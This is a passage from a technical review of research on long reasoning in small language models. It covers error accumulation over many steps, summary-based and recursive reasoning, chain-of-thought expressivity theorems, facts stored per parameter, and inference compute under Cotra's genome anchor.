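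All but the two 4-billion-parameter models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of still being right after 15 turns. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, its chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69. In both families, larger models lasted for many more turns, whether or not they reasoned first. Greater size therefore helps even when a small model has all the knowledge a task requires. The researchers suggest that large models may contain redundant circuits whose errors cancel out, but majority voting, which imitates this by combining several answers, helped only marginally.

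The models also became less accurate as the task went on, so their errors were not independent. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the record of earlier turns with one that contained a chosen share of wrong answers, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They scored only the latest addition, so an earlier mistake in the total was not counted again. With a fully correct record, larger models did better, and three with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect. As the share of wrong answers rose, accuracy fell at every size. Because the models are trained to produce plausible continuations of text, a record full of mistakes seems to lead them to make more.

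Reasoning training removed this effect. Qwen3 models in thinking mode were just as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to produce correct answers instead of likely continuations. But the software also deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, and the models' new reasoning did not refer back to their old answers, so they may have started afresh each time. The experiment can't show whether a model's own mistakes make it less accurate within one long chain of thought, where all the earlier text stays in the context.

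A second test comes closer to that case. The researchers gave each model many words at once and looked for the longest list it could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without intermediate reasoning, no model they tested managed more than six words, and DeepSeek-V3 failed at four. DeepSeek-R1, which has the same number of parameters but has learned to reason at length, managed over 100. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If GPT-5 could never correct an error, its result would imply an accuracy of about 99.99% per word. Adding a list is unusually easy for a long task, because a model could in principle add many of the numbers in parallel. Multiplying a chain of small matrices is harder to do in parallel. Reasoning let models go much further on that task too, while models without it failed to multiply even two matrices.

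Asking a model to check its work was much less effective than training it to reason. When Sinha and colleagues told models to recompute the total before each new turn, the Gemma3 models improved at first but then ran out of context sooner. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved, and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes during the check. Hiding all but the most recent turns worked better for Gemma3-12B. This suits a running total, where only the latest value matters, but it would remove necessary information from most mathematical arguments.

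### Exact state tracking

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, are more pessimistic about long reasoning. In their main task, a model gets a list of 8, 12 or 16 items and must write out a sequence of swaps between neighbours that turns it into a target list. A problem's depth is the smallest number of swaps needed. A program applies the model's swaps and accepts only an exact match. GPT-4o solved 78% of problems at depth 10, 34% at depth 30 and fewer than 10% beyond depth 50.

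Constant, independent errors would produce a slower decline. A model that completes 10 steps 78% of the time should complete 30 steps 47% of the time and 50 steps 29% of the time. Guo and colleagues fit the results with an error rate that rises along the chain:

error at step d = 0.02 + 0.001 × d

This gives 3% at step 10 and 7% at step 50. They attribute the rise to attention spreading over more text, which makes it less reliable at finding the current state of the list. Part of the decline may simply come from longer lists, which are harder to copy correctly at each step. Eight items are never more than 28 neighbouring swaps from any target, so all problems that need more than 28 swaps use longer lists.

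The researchers tested twelve models, and the smallest with a published size has 7 billion parameters. The table shows eight of the twelve. Its last two columns give accuracy on problems deeper than 20 swaps, first with ordinary reasoning and then with access to an exact search program.

| Model | Depth at which accuracy falls to 50% | Reasoning alone | With the search program |
|---|---|---|---|
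| Qwen2.5-7B | 19 | 17.2 | 76.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20 | 18.4 | 78.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 28 | 24.6 | 85.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 28 | 27.8 | 87.9 |
| GPT-4o | 22 | 28.3 | 89.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27 | 34.8 | 93.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29 | 39.7 | 93.1 |
| o3-mini | 31 | 42.1 | 94.2 |

The first column of figures is what Guo and colleagues call the deterministic horizon, which is unrelated to Cotra's effective horizon length. The deterministic horizon rises by only 40% to 47% when a model becomes about nine times larger. Using the search program helps far more than increasing model size. The 7-billion-parameter model with the program beats every model that reasons alone, and its remaining failures come from formatting and copying errors when it passes the problem to the program.

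Guo and colleagues conclude that the limit lies in the architecture, mainly because training barely helped. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 solutions of the shortest possible length, and its accuracy on deep problems rose by 0.9 points. This is a weak test of what training can do, because small models in the distillation experiments also gained nothing from 7,500 long solutions but did well with 300,000. The shortest possible solutions also contain no checking or backtracking, so the model could not learn from them how to recover from errors. Stopping too early caused 21% of the failures the researchers analysed, which doesn't look like a limit of attention.

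Guo and colleagues' own theory does not establish a fixed limit. They estimate that attention can carry far more information in total than these puzzles need, and the measured spread of attention accounts for only about 11% of the growth in errors. Their conference slides nevertheless state that attention can no longer track state after about 20 exact steps. GPT-5's sum of 2,176 numbers contradicts this as a general rule. A running total is easier to keep than a list of 16 items, so the number of steps a model can manage probably depends heavily on how much it must carry from each step to the next.

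### Whether more reasoning makes answers worse

The experiments mostly show that problems which need more steps are harder, which doesn't establish the slides' further claim that long reasoning causes these failures. Testing whether length itself does harm requires varying how much a model writes about the same problem. Guo and colleagues did this in one condition by encouraging the models to reason for longer, and accuracy rose by 0.6 to 1.2 points. Telling the models the correct number of steps raised it by 3.6 to 6.9 points. The models may therefore have been choosing poor lengths, though the correct number is also a useful hint about the solution.

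Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Limited Reasoning Space* that each problem has a best range of computation, beyond which accuracy can collapse. They attribute the collapse to methods that fix a plan in advance without regard to what the model can handle. In their account, too much planning then produces redundant feedback that interferes with the reasoning. Their method, Halo, measures the model's uncertainty before deciding how much further to plan, and they report that it beats fixed plans on long tasks. If they are right, the harm comes from how a system uses its extra tokens, and better control of planning can avoid it without a larger model.

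Small models sometimes write text that can't help them, as when Qwen3.5-4B repeated one sentence until it reached its length limit. The finding that wrong answers are longer than right ones is weaker evidence of this, because hard problems cause both long answers and mistakes.

### Reasoning from summaries

*Reasoning Cache* (Wu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that a model rarely makes good use of more tokens than it had in training. The length limit in reinforcement learning trains it to stop early. If it is made to continue, it has to work from a kind of context that was absent from its training, and its text often becomes repetitive.

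Their method breaks a long computation into turns of familiar length:

1. The model reasons about the problem for up to 16,000 tokens.
2. It summarises its methods and conclusions in a paragraph or two.
3. The software deletes the reasoning and keeps the summary.
4. The model reasons again from the problem and the summary, and the cycle repeats.

Twelve turns allow 192,000 tokens of reasoning, but the model never attends to much more than 16,000 at once. Attention takes about a twelfth of the computation that a single chain of the same total length would need, and the KV cache stays small.

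For training, the researchers give a model a problem together with a summary from an earlier turn, let it make eight attempts and reward the correct ones. They store the summaries and start later training from them, so the model can practise the tenth turn without generating the first nine. Training Qwen3-4B-Instruct this way produced RCT-4B, which the table compares with other 4-billion-parameter models. FrontierScience consists of olympiad-style problems in physics, chemistry and biology. None of the training problems were about science.

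| Model and method | Token limit | HMMT November 2025 | IMO-AnswerBench | FrontierScience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, one chain | 16,000 | 39.8 | 40.9 | 23.3 |
| The same after ordinary reinforcement learning, one chain | 32,000 | 48.3 | 42.1 | 21.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, one chain | 81,000 | 62.5 | 53.8 | 25.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct with summaries | 192,000 to 256,000 | 56.7 | 46.3 | 29.5 |
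| The same after ordinary reinforcement learning, with summaries | 192,000 to 256,000 | 60.2 | 53.4 | 33.5 |
| RCT-4B with summaries | 192,000 to 256,000 | 66.3 | 58.0 | 34.1 |

On HMMT, the summaries alone added 17 points to the original model's score, and the special training added nearly 10 more. RCT-4B scored close to 70% with 512,000 tokens. On science, the summaries added about 6 points and the special training nearly 5 more. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning did not improve with a single chain, but with summaries it scored within a point of RCT-4B.

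RCT-4B's lead over Qwen3-4B-Thinking is much smaller, about four points on each mathematics test in the table, and RCT-4B had a far larger token limit. On the 2025 AIME, RCT-4B trails 74.9 to 81.3. Wu and colleagues put more weight on the newer tests, which appeared after the models' training data. That is reasonable, but the comparison doesn't show how much better summaries are than a single chain in a model that has already learned to reason at length. Qwen3-4B-Thinking gained less from summaries than the instruction-following model did, because it sometimes ignored them or left important details out of them.

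The method works partly by giving the model a chance to check its earlier work. When the researchers classified what the model did with its summaries, it most often verified an earlier result, and next most often tried a different approach. Deleting the old reasoning also keeps the model from seeing many of its mistakes, much as the short window did in the running-sum task. The original model scored 50.0 on HMMT when it reread its full previous attempt before refining it, compared with 56.7 when it used summaries. A summary can still preserve a wrong conclusion, and one that is too short leaves out useful work.

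To test whether long reasoning can solve new problems, Wu and colleagues collected problems that the original model had failed in all 256 separate attempts. With summaries and 256,000 tokens per attempt, the original model solved 20% of them at least once in 16 attempts, and RCT-4B solved nearly 35%. Sixteen attempts of 256,000 tokens contain as much text as 256 attempts of 16,000, so longer reasoning seems to have solved problems that repeated attempts had not. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit, because a second batch of 256 separate attempts would also have solved a few problems that the first batch missed by chance.

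*QED-Nano* (2026) used the same method to train a small model to write mathematical proofs. Within a single turn, the model performed about as well as a version trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. This fits the view that the method teaches a model to build on earlier work but doesn't much improve each stretch of reasoning.

### A 3-billion-parameter model that calls itself

In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) let a model divide a problem into parts and start a fresh copy of itself on each one, rather than continue a single line of reasoning from a summary. Each copy works in its own context, returns only its answer, and can start further copies.

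The researchers tested this on satisfiability problems, where the task is to decide whether any assignment of true and false to a set of variables meets every condition in a list. The conditions are called clauses, and the model is given them as a puzzle in ordinary language. It picks a variable, assumes it is true and passes the simplified problem to a copy of itself. If the copy finds a contradiction, the model tries false. Every copy is also given the original puzzle. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on records of a standard search algorithm that works this way, using problems with up to 30 clauses. The hard test problems had 31 to 50.

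| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 65.1 | 58.1 | 52.9 |
| GPT-4o | 69.9 | 55.2 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 88.0 | 64.8 | 51.4 |
| Recursive 3B model | 98 | 95 | 64 |

The comparison heavily favours the small model. The other models had only a prompt, weren't trained on the search algorithm and couldn't call themselves, and their scores come from an earlier paper. GPT-4o was also about two years old by then. The result shows that 3 billion parameters are enough to carry out this search on small problems, which an ordinary program does perfectly, but not that the model reasons better than the larger ones in general.

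The 64% accuracy on hard problems is above chance, but the test had only 100 of them, so the standard error is about 5 points. If a failed search still gives the right answer half the time, the model searched correctly on about 90% of the medium problems and 28% of the hard ones. A wrong answer from a copy can still lead to an error in the model that called it, and this can happen more often in longer searches.

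A second experiment isolates the effect of recursion better. Yang and colleagues trained a model with 3.18 million parameters to work out which player can force a win on a 4 × 4 Go board. They used the same model and the same solved positions for three formats: a single chain of thought, a chain that erases finished work and keeps summaries, and recursive calls. On positions like those in training, the model reproduced the whole search correctly for 73%, 71% and 92% respectively. When the test searches were longer than any in training, the figures were 1%, 6% and 39%. The single chain needed up to 16,356 tokens of context, while the recursive version needed at most 54. Isolated contexts therefore made a large difference to a model of fixed size, though the recursive version still failed on most of the longer searches.

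### What size, training and structure each improve

Larger models make fewer errors per step, but on the swapping puzzles it takes many more parameters to reason accurately for longer. Guo and colleagues find that a rule in which the 50% depth grows as the number of parameters to the power 0.16 fits their four open models at least as well as their preferred rule. Under that rule, doubling the depth takes about 76 times as many parameters. A 3-billion-parameter model would have a 50% depth of 16 or 17 swaps and a genome-sized model about 13, although they tested no models that small. If the rule holds, a small model has a lower 50% depth than a large one, but the gap is much smaller than their difference in size suggests.

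Training can have a much larger effect than adding parameters, as shown by the gap between DeepSeek-V3 and R1, which are the same size. Training also addressed models' tendency to repeat earlier errors, which extra parameters did not. Summaries and recursive calls help most when long contexts are the problem, because they keep each stretch of reasoning short. Where an exact program exists for a calculation, having the model use it avoids nearly all the accumulated error.

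None of these methods makes up for frequent errors within a short stretch of reasoning, because a model that makes them will write misleading summaries and return wrong answers to the copies that called it. What matters most for a small model is therefore how reliably it completes and checks one stretch of a few thousand tokens. These studies did not measure that in a 3-billion-parameter model with reasoning training as extensive as VibeThinker-3B's.

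## Theory of what extra steps supply and what parameters must hold

Extra tokens let a model take more steps in sequence than its layers allow, and several theorems describe how much this adds. Parameters store facts and methods, and researchers have measured roughly how many facts they can hold.

### Why one pass has a limit

VibeThinker-3B, like nearly all current language models, is a transformer. A transformer passes each token through a fixed stack of layers, and each layer can use only what the layers below it have computed. VibeThinker-3B has 36 layers, so a calculation within one pass can have at most 36 stages in a row. A longer question increases the parallel work in each layer but adds no stages. When the model writes a token and reads it back, a result from the top of the stack becomes input at the bottom, and another 36 stages begin.

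In a 36-layer model, a chain of 20,000 tokens runs through 720,000 layers in sequence. Adding parameters is a poor way to get the same effect. The parameter count grows with layers × width², so if depth and width grow together, a model with ten times as many layers needs a thousand times as many parameters, and a single pass still runs through only 360 layers.

This comparison somewhat overstates what the chain can do, because very little information travels from the top of the stack back to the bottom. A token from a vocabulary of 131,072 carries at most 17 bits, whereas each layer of VibeThinker-3B passes 2,048 numbers to the next. When the model processes a later token, each layer can also use the numbers computed for earlier tokens, but only those from the same layer.

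### Five cups and a list of instructions

Suppose five cups, labelled A to E, stand in a row, and a model must work out their final order after a long list of instructions rearranges them. If the first instruction swaps the first two cups and the second moves the first cup in the row to the end, the row becomes ACDEB. Following the same instructions in the opposite order gives CBDEA. Mathematicians call this problem composing permutations. Order doesn't matter when adding up a list of numbers, so a model can do that by counting how often each number occurs.

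A model that writes down the row after every instruction needs to apply only one instruction per step. If it answers at once, it has to combine all the instructions within its layers. It can do some of this in parallel by merging neighbouring instructions into pairs, then the pairs into fours, and so on, which takes ten rounds for 1,024 instructions. But the number of rounds grows with the length of the list, and the model has a fixed number of layers.

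Li, Liu and colleagues proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) that a transformer of fixed depth can't solve this problem for lists of every length without a chain of thought, but can with a chain whose length is proportional to the list's. The impossibility result assumes that two classes of problems, TC⁰ and NC¹, are different, which researchers widely believe but haven't proved. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve when each gate may read any number of inputs and take a majority vote. NC¹ allows the depth to grow with the logarithm of the input's length, as in the pairing method.

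They also trained small transformers on the task. Without a chain, most were no better than chance. Some of these models had to predict the intermediate rows during training, so they had the same information as the models with a chain, but they still did badly because they could not read the rows back.

*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured how many instructions a model can follow in a single pass. The instructions rearranged five objects, using 60 of the 120 possible rearrangements. Without a reasoning chain, models with two, four and eight layers could follow about 8, 30 and 110 instructions respectively, regardless of the list's length. With a chain, the four-layer model was right every time on lists of up to 128 instructions. When the researchers replaced its finished chain with meaningless filler, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the 1.7% expected from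 guessing. The benefit therefore came from the chain's content rather than from the extra tokens.

### How much a chain can add

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, compared transformers with Turing machines, abstract computers that read and write one symbol at a time and can run any algorithm. Let n be the length of the input and t the number of tokens the model writes before answering. Leaving out logarithmic factors on the right, they proved that

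TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(t² + n²)

TIME(t) is the set of problems a Turing machine can solve in about t steps, and CoT(t) is the set that some transformer can solve with about t tokens. The left inclusion means that a transformer can do in t tokens anything a Turing machine can do in t steps. The right inclusion limits the transformer to what a Turing machine can do in about t² + n² steps. The table shows what this and related results imply for chains of different lengths.

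| Tokens written before the answer | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n | Little or nothing more |
| Proportional to n | Everything a machine with a fixed number of internal states can solve, including the cups problem |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems an ordinary computer can solve in a time that is a fixed power of n |

The positive results assume an idealised transformer. Its numerical precision grows slowly with the length of the text, and its attention gives equal weight to the best-matching tokens and none to the others. It can't attend to the token it is processing, and it can normalise selected parts of its internal vectors separately. These assumptions may matter less than they seem. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, a survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), lists a more recent proof that transformers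 with ordinary attention can simulate any Turing machine if their chains can be as long as necessary.

Li and colleagues reached a similar conclusion without needing precision to grow. They proved that a transformer can simulate any circuit of T simple logic gates by writing T tokens. Each token is the output of one gate. To compute each output, the model uses attention to fetch the values of the two earlier gates or inputs that feed the gate, then applies AND, OR or NOT.

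Both constructions still have to store the program somewhere. In the circuit proof, the instructions for each gate are in the position encodings, numbers that mark each token's position in the text. A larger circuit needs a longer list of instructions, and each input length can need a different list. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction uses one transformer for inputs of every length, but its parameters must still encode the Turing machine's rules. A chain can apply a stored method thousands of times without separate parameters for each repetition, but the model must still store the method unless it can derive it or the prompt supplies it.

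### What the theorems leave open

These are proofs that suitable parameters exist, but training may not find them. Li and colleagues trained their models on chains they had designed by hand, and in He and colleagues' experiments, training failed even where a solution was available. For one other family of operations, a transformer of fixed depth can in principle handle lists of any length without a chain, but the models trained on these operations were right only a quarter of the time on lists of length 128.

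He and colleagues also trained models to write down only every second result, or fewer, so each step had to combine several instructions. Accuracy stayed at chance. They conclude that a chain helps only when its length grows with the input, but a chain that records every fourth result also grows with the input. When training labelled every intermediate result, the four-layer model could follow about 30 instructions in a single pass, so the obstacle was probably training rather than depth. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) addresses this gap in the theory, as its title indicates, by proving that training can succeed in some settings.

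General language models show the same difference between what is possible and what training has produced. He and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B a description of the rearrangement problem in words and a complete table of what each operation does. With a full chain of thought, the model was right 62% of the time on lists of four operations and 29% on lists of eight. A four-layer transformer trained only for this task could handle lists of 128 operations without an error. Qwen3-32B had more than enough parameters to hold the procedure, but it didn't carry it out reliably.

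A chain that is long enough in theory can also be too long to generate in practice. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that a quadratic number of tokens is enough to decide whether a path connects two points in a network of one-way links. For an input of 1,000 tokens, that is on the order of a million tokens, about 15 times the window in which VibeThinker-3B trained. If a problem needs a cubic number of tokens, the same input requires a billion, which would take 24 days at the 2.1 milliseconds per token estimated earlier for a model of this size. Merrill and Sabharwal call running a large model for a polynomial number of passes "likely intractable in practice". The proofs also assume that every step is correct, and models make more errors as chains get longer.

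The theorems also don't establish that competition mathematics needs many steps in sequence. He et al. tested this indirectly by erasing the chains of thought of four reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and making them answer at once. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell by a similar amount at every size, 52 to 60 percentage points, to between 13% and 33%. The largest model remained the most accurate, so more parameters do seem to let a model solve more problems in one pass. This is good evidence that these models depend on their chains, but weaker evidence that the problems require them, because nobody had trained the models to answer without them.

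### How many facts a parameter can hold

Long reasoning can replace stored knowledge only where the model can derive that knowledge from other information in its parameters or the question. A model that doesn't store the quadratic formula can derive it by completing the square, but it can't work out a person's birthday if neither source contains the information needed.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, estimated how much knowledge fits in a parameter. They invented people with randomly chosen birth dates, birth cities, universities, subjects and employers, wrote short biographies of them, and trained models only on those biographies. Because the details were random, a model could get them right only by storing them, and the researchers could calculate how much information that required. A birth date drawn from 12 months, 28 days and 200 years has 67,200 possible values,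 so storing it takes about 16 bits. All the details of one person take about 48 bits, and the name adds a few more.

After training, they measured how well each model predicted the names and details, and from that calculated the smallest number of bits it must have stored. The result was about 2 bits per parameter across a wide range of model sizes, depths and datasets. By this estimate, a model needs roughly 260 million parameters to store the names and details of ten million of these people.

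That figure is for ideal conditions, and the main departures from them reduce it:

- A model needs to see each fact about 1,000 times in training to reach 2 bits per parameter. With 100 exposures, it reaches about 1 bit.
- Storing each parameter in 8 bits costs nothing, but 4 bits reduces the capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter.
- If seven-eighths of the training text is junk, the capacity for useful facts seen 100 times falls by a factor of 20. Marking the useful text with a special token reduces the loss to a factor of 2.

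A mixture-of-experts model that used only 8.8% of its parameters on each token had a capacity for storing facts within a factor of 1.3 of an ordinary model with the same total number of parameters. So the total number of parameters matters much more for storing facts than the number used on each token.

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, cites a later and higher estimate of about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-style models, from Morris and colleagues in 2025. Morris and colleagues measured memorisation separately from generalisation, so their figure and the earlier one don't measure quite the same thing. The gap between the two estimates is small compared with the differences in size between models.

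At 2 bits per parameter, a 3-billion-parameter model can hold 6 billion bits and a 750-million-parameter model can hold 1.5 billion. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English-language textbooks together contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge. A small model could therefore hold a great deal of science if its developers devoted most of its capacity to it, but it would probably hold far less after ordinary training on web text.

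Li's own study tests real models instead of synthetic ones. Li, who works at Pine AI, sorted 1,400 factual questions into seven groups, from common knowledge to very obscure facts, and calibrated the test on 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters. Each tenfold increase in parameters raised accuracy by about 16 percentage points. Among models of the same size, newer releases improved by an estimated 0.13 points a month, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. A trend in general benchmarks had implied 1.3 points a month.

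The link with model size is partly built into the test. Li grouped questions by which of six models, ordered from small to large, could answer them, and dropped questions that a smaller model got right and a larger one got wrong. This design is less likely to explain the lack of progress over time, although the test could miss some improvement in newer models that decline to answer more often.

Reasoning before answering raised accuracy by an average of only 2.3 points across 30 pairs of models. It helped most on moderately obscure facts and not at all on the most obscure. But the gain varied widely, and on the second most obscure group, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 16.5% without reasoning and 46.4% with it. The model must have already stored the extra facts in its parameters or derived them from what was stored there, so accuracy without reasoning can greatly understate how much a large model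 has stored.

### Does reasoning compress better than knowledge?

Xu and colleagues propose the Parametric Compression-Coverage Hypothesis, which holds that reasoning with checkable answers consists mainly of searching, satisfying constraints, correcting errors and combining steps. A model can reuse these few skills on every problem, so they fit into a compact core. General knowledge has no such core, because each fact or unusual situation needs its own capacity. The hypothesis therefore predicts that small models can catch up with large ones in mathematics and programming but not on tests of broad knowledge.

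VibeThinker-3B's scores fit this. It nearly matches GLM-5 on the 2026 AIME but trails it by 16 points on GPQA-Diamond, though its specialised training in code and mathematics could also explain the gap. The table, from Xu and colleagues' own comparisons, shows how much scores vary among models of similar size.

| Model | Parameters | AIME 2026 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 3B | 41.0 | 41.7 |
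| Hunyuan-4B-Instruct | 4B | 57.7 | 61.1 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 | 4B | 79.0 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4B | 84.0 | 76.2 |
| VibeThinker-3B | 3B | 94.3 | 70.2 |
| Phi4-Reasoning-Plus | 14B | 73.6 | 81.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20B | 90.2 | 71.5 |
| GLM-5 | 744B | 95.8 | 86.0 |

GPQA-Diamond scores span 34 points among the five models with 3 or 4 billion parameters, more than twice the gap between VibeThinker-3B and GLM-5. GPT-OSS-20B has nearly seven times as many parameters as VibeThinker-3B but scores only 1.3 points higher. Phi4-Reasoning-Plus is smaller than GPT-OSS-20B but does better on science and worse on mathematics. Differences in training could therefore easily explain why VibeThinker-3B trails GLM-5. GPQA-Diamond scores also depend on reasoning, so they don't measure knowledge alone.

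Other work better supports the half of the hypothesis about knowledge. Allen-Zhu and Li found a nearly constant limit on facts per parameter, and in Li's study factual recall at a given model size didn't improve between 2023 and 2026. Over part of the same period, the best 2024 AIME score for a model with 1.5 billion parameters nearly tripled. K2 Horizon 0.9B shows the same split between mathematics and science, though its training may also have favoured mathematics.

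The claim about reasoning is harder to assess, because nobody has measured how many parameters the supposed core needs. *Does Reasoning Require Scale?*, a blog post from February 2026, argues that training matters more than size. It compares MobileLLM-R1's 15.5% on the AIME with scores under 1% for the larger OLMo-2 and SmolLM-2. The post acknowledges that the comparison is unfair, since only MobileLLM-R1 was trained specifically for reasoning. It also warns that mathematics is unusually easy to verify and that other kinds of reasoning may not compress as well. VibeThinker-3B's deficit on OJBench is a reason for similar caution about the hardest programming problems.

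An experiment could separate the effects of size and data. Researchers would pretrain models of perhaps 1, 3, 10 and 30 billion parameters, once on text rich in science and once on the same number of tokens of text rich in code and mathematics, then give them all the same reasoning training. If data explains the gap, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on the science-rich text should come close to the 30-billion-parameter one on science questions. If coverage explains it, the small model should stay well behind with either mixture.

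The researchers should also ask each science question twice, once alone and once with the necessary facts in the prompt. If a small model lacks only knowledge, supplying the facts should close most of its gap with a large one. If it still falls behind, it has trouble reasoning or using what it reads. This test needs no new training, so anyone could run it now on VibeThinker-3B and GLM-5. Invented facts, like the biographies Allen-Zhu and Li made up, would make the results easier to interpret, because the researchers would know exactly what each model had seen.

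### Reusing the same layers without writing text

A looped transformer sends its internal lists of numbers through the same layers several times before it produces an output. This adds sequential steps without adding parameters or reducing each intermediate result to a token. Jonas Geiping and colleagues trained one with 3.5 billion parameters in 2025, and its scores on reasoning tests rose as it repeated its middle layers more often. They point out that a fixed number of repetitions has the same kind of limit as a single pass. The number of repetitions has to grow with the problem to avoid that limit, as the length of a written chain of reasoning does.

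Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's *Less is More* (2025) describes a much smaller example, the Tiny Recursive Model. Its two-layer network has about 7 million parameters, less than a hundredth of the genome anchor's 750 million. The model repeatedly uses this network to revise a draft answer and a set of internal notes. It scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. On the harder ARC-AGI-2 it scored about 8%. Many far larger language models scored lower at the time.

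The comparison with language models is very uneven, however, because the Tiny Recursive Model can't read a question in words, and Jolicoeur-Martineau trained separate versions for ARC, Sudoku and mazes. The ARC version also trained on the worked examples that accompany the test puzzles, so its training covered each rule it was tested on. The model's success shows that, with repeated revision, a few million parameters can do well when all of them serve one kind of puzzle. A general model must also store language, facts and methods for many subjects, and work out from the question which of them to use. The puzzle results give no estimate of how many parameters that takes.

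## Counting inference compute in the genome anchor

The genome anchor combines few parameters with a lot of computation. A small model that writes 50,000 tokens about one question does something similar, though how similar depends on how one counts the computation. Cotra's formula fixes F, the computation per subjective second, at 10¹⁶ FLOP. She wrote it before language models learned to reason at length, and it doesn't specify how to count tokens that a model generates only as intermediate reasoning.

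### Two ways to count a subjective second

A subjective second depends on how much data a model processes, not on clock time, so F does not depend on hardware speed. Epoch AI quotes an example from Cotra in which a language model performs 1,000 times as many FLOP per second as the brain but also processes 3,000 to 4,000 words a second. The model does about as much computation per subjective second as a person, because faster chips shorten its subjective seconds without adding computation to each one.

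Hidden reasoning makes the subjective second ambiguous. Suppose a person reads a 60-word AIME problem in under 20 seconds and then thinks for several minutes, while a model reads it and writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning. If only the text of the problem counted as data, both would finish in under 20 subjective seconds, however long they thought. The definition therefore needs a rule for counting reasoning, and there are two natural candidates.

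The token convention counts every token the model reads or writes as experience. At four tokens per subjective second, roughly a human reading speed, a 50,000-token answer lasts 12,500 subjective seconds, or about three and a half hours. Longer reasoning makes the task last longer but doesn't raise F, apart from some extra attention compute.

Under the human-time convention, F is the total computation a model spends on a task divided by the time a competent person needs for it. Longer reasoning therefore raises F.

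The token convention is closer to Cotra's wording. When she estimated how many forward passes a model needs, she imagined one token per pass at the speed of human speech, reading or typing. But F is meant to compare a model with a working brain, and the human-time convention suits that purpose better because a brain computes during silent thought as well as during reading. There is also a precedent for using human time in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), where the evaluation organisation METR measures a task's length by how long people take to do it.

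### Twelve minutes on an AIME problem

The AIME gives contestants three hours for 15 problems, or 12 minutes each. Under the human-time convention, the genome anchor therefore allows

10¹⁶ FLOP per second × 720 seconds = 7.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

for one problem. VibeThinker-3B uses about 7 × 10¹⁴ FLOP to write 50,000 tokens, which is about 11,000 times less. If it makes 32 attempts of that length, as in its claim-level voting procedure, it uses about 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP and is still 340 times short. Checking the claims would add a little more. The memory traffic on a busy server would take up far more of the chip's time than this arithmetic does, but F counts operations, so the traffic doesn't belong in it.

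By Cotra's central estimate, the brain would perform about 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 12 minutes, 34 times as many as the model performs in its 32 attempts.

The model solves most of the problems with less computation than the anchor allows. Artificial networks may need less computation than brains for this kind of work, or competition mathematics may occupy only a small part of a brain that is also handling vision, hearing and balance. The calculation can't distinguish between these explanations, and neither establishes how much computation a transformative model would need.

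A small model would have to generate millions of tokens to use the whole allowance. With VibeThinker-3B's full attention, a single chain would reach 7.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP at about 7 million tokens, with nearly all of the computation going to attention. If the model worked from summaries in stretches of 16,000 tokens, it would need about 860 million tokens. Generating them would take three weeks at the 2.1 milliseconds per token estimated earlier for a single user. A model of genome size, at 1.5 billion FLOP per token, would have to generate 6.7 million tokens for every second of human work.

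### Computation per parameter

Cotra's main doubt about the literal reading of the genome anchor concerned the ratio of computation to parameters, so the next table divides each figure by the parameter count. The first row assumes that a model writes four tokens a second for as long as the person works. It leaves out the computation for attention, which would add little for such a short answer.

| Case | FLOP per human second | FLOP per parameter per human second | Factor by which the ratio falls short of the anchor |
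|---|---|---|---|
| 3B model writing four tokens a second | 2.4 × 10¹⁰ | 8 | 1.7 million |
| 3B model, one 50,000-token answer in place of 12 minutes' work | 9.3 × 10¹¹ | about 300 | 43,000 |
| The same with 32 attempts | 3 × 10¹³ | about 10,000 | 1,300 |
| Genome anchor | 10¹⁶ | 13 million | – |

Long reasoning and voting together raise the ratio more than a thousandfold, which is halfway from ordinary use to the genome anchor on a logarithmic scale. The ratio would have to rise about another thousandfold to reach the anchor. This shortfall is four times the shortfall in total computation because VibeThinker-3B has four times as many parameters as the anchor.

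The ratio also exceeds what Cotra expected of ordinary networks. Her ranges gave 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second, with a central figure of about 30. The ratio for a single long answer is ten times that central figure, and the ratio for 32 attempts is ten times the top of the range. The model is a standard transformer, so a high ratio doesn't require the exotic architecture she had in mind. However, her objection was about computation per parameter per timestep. If each token is a timestep, as under the token convention, the ratio is still about 2 FLOP per parameter plus attention, and long reasoning has hardly changed it.

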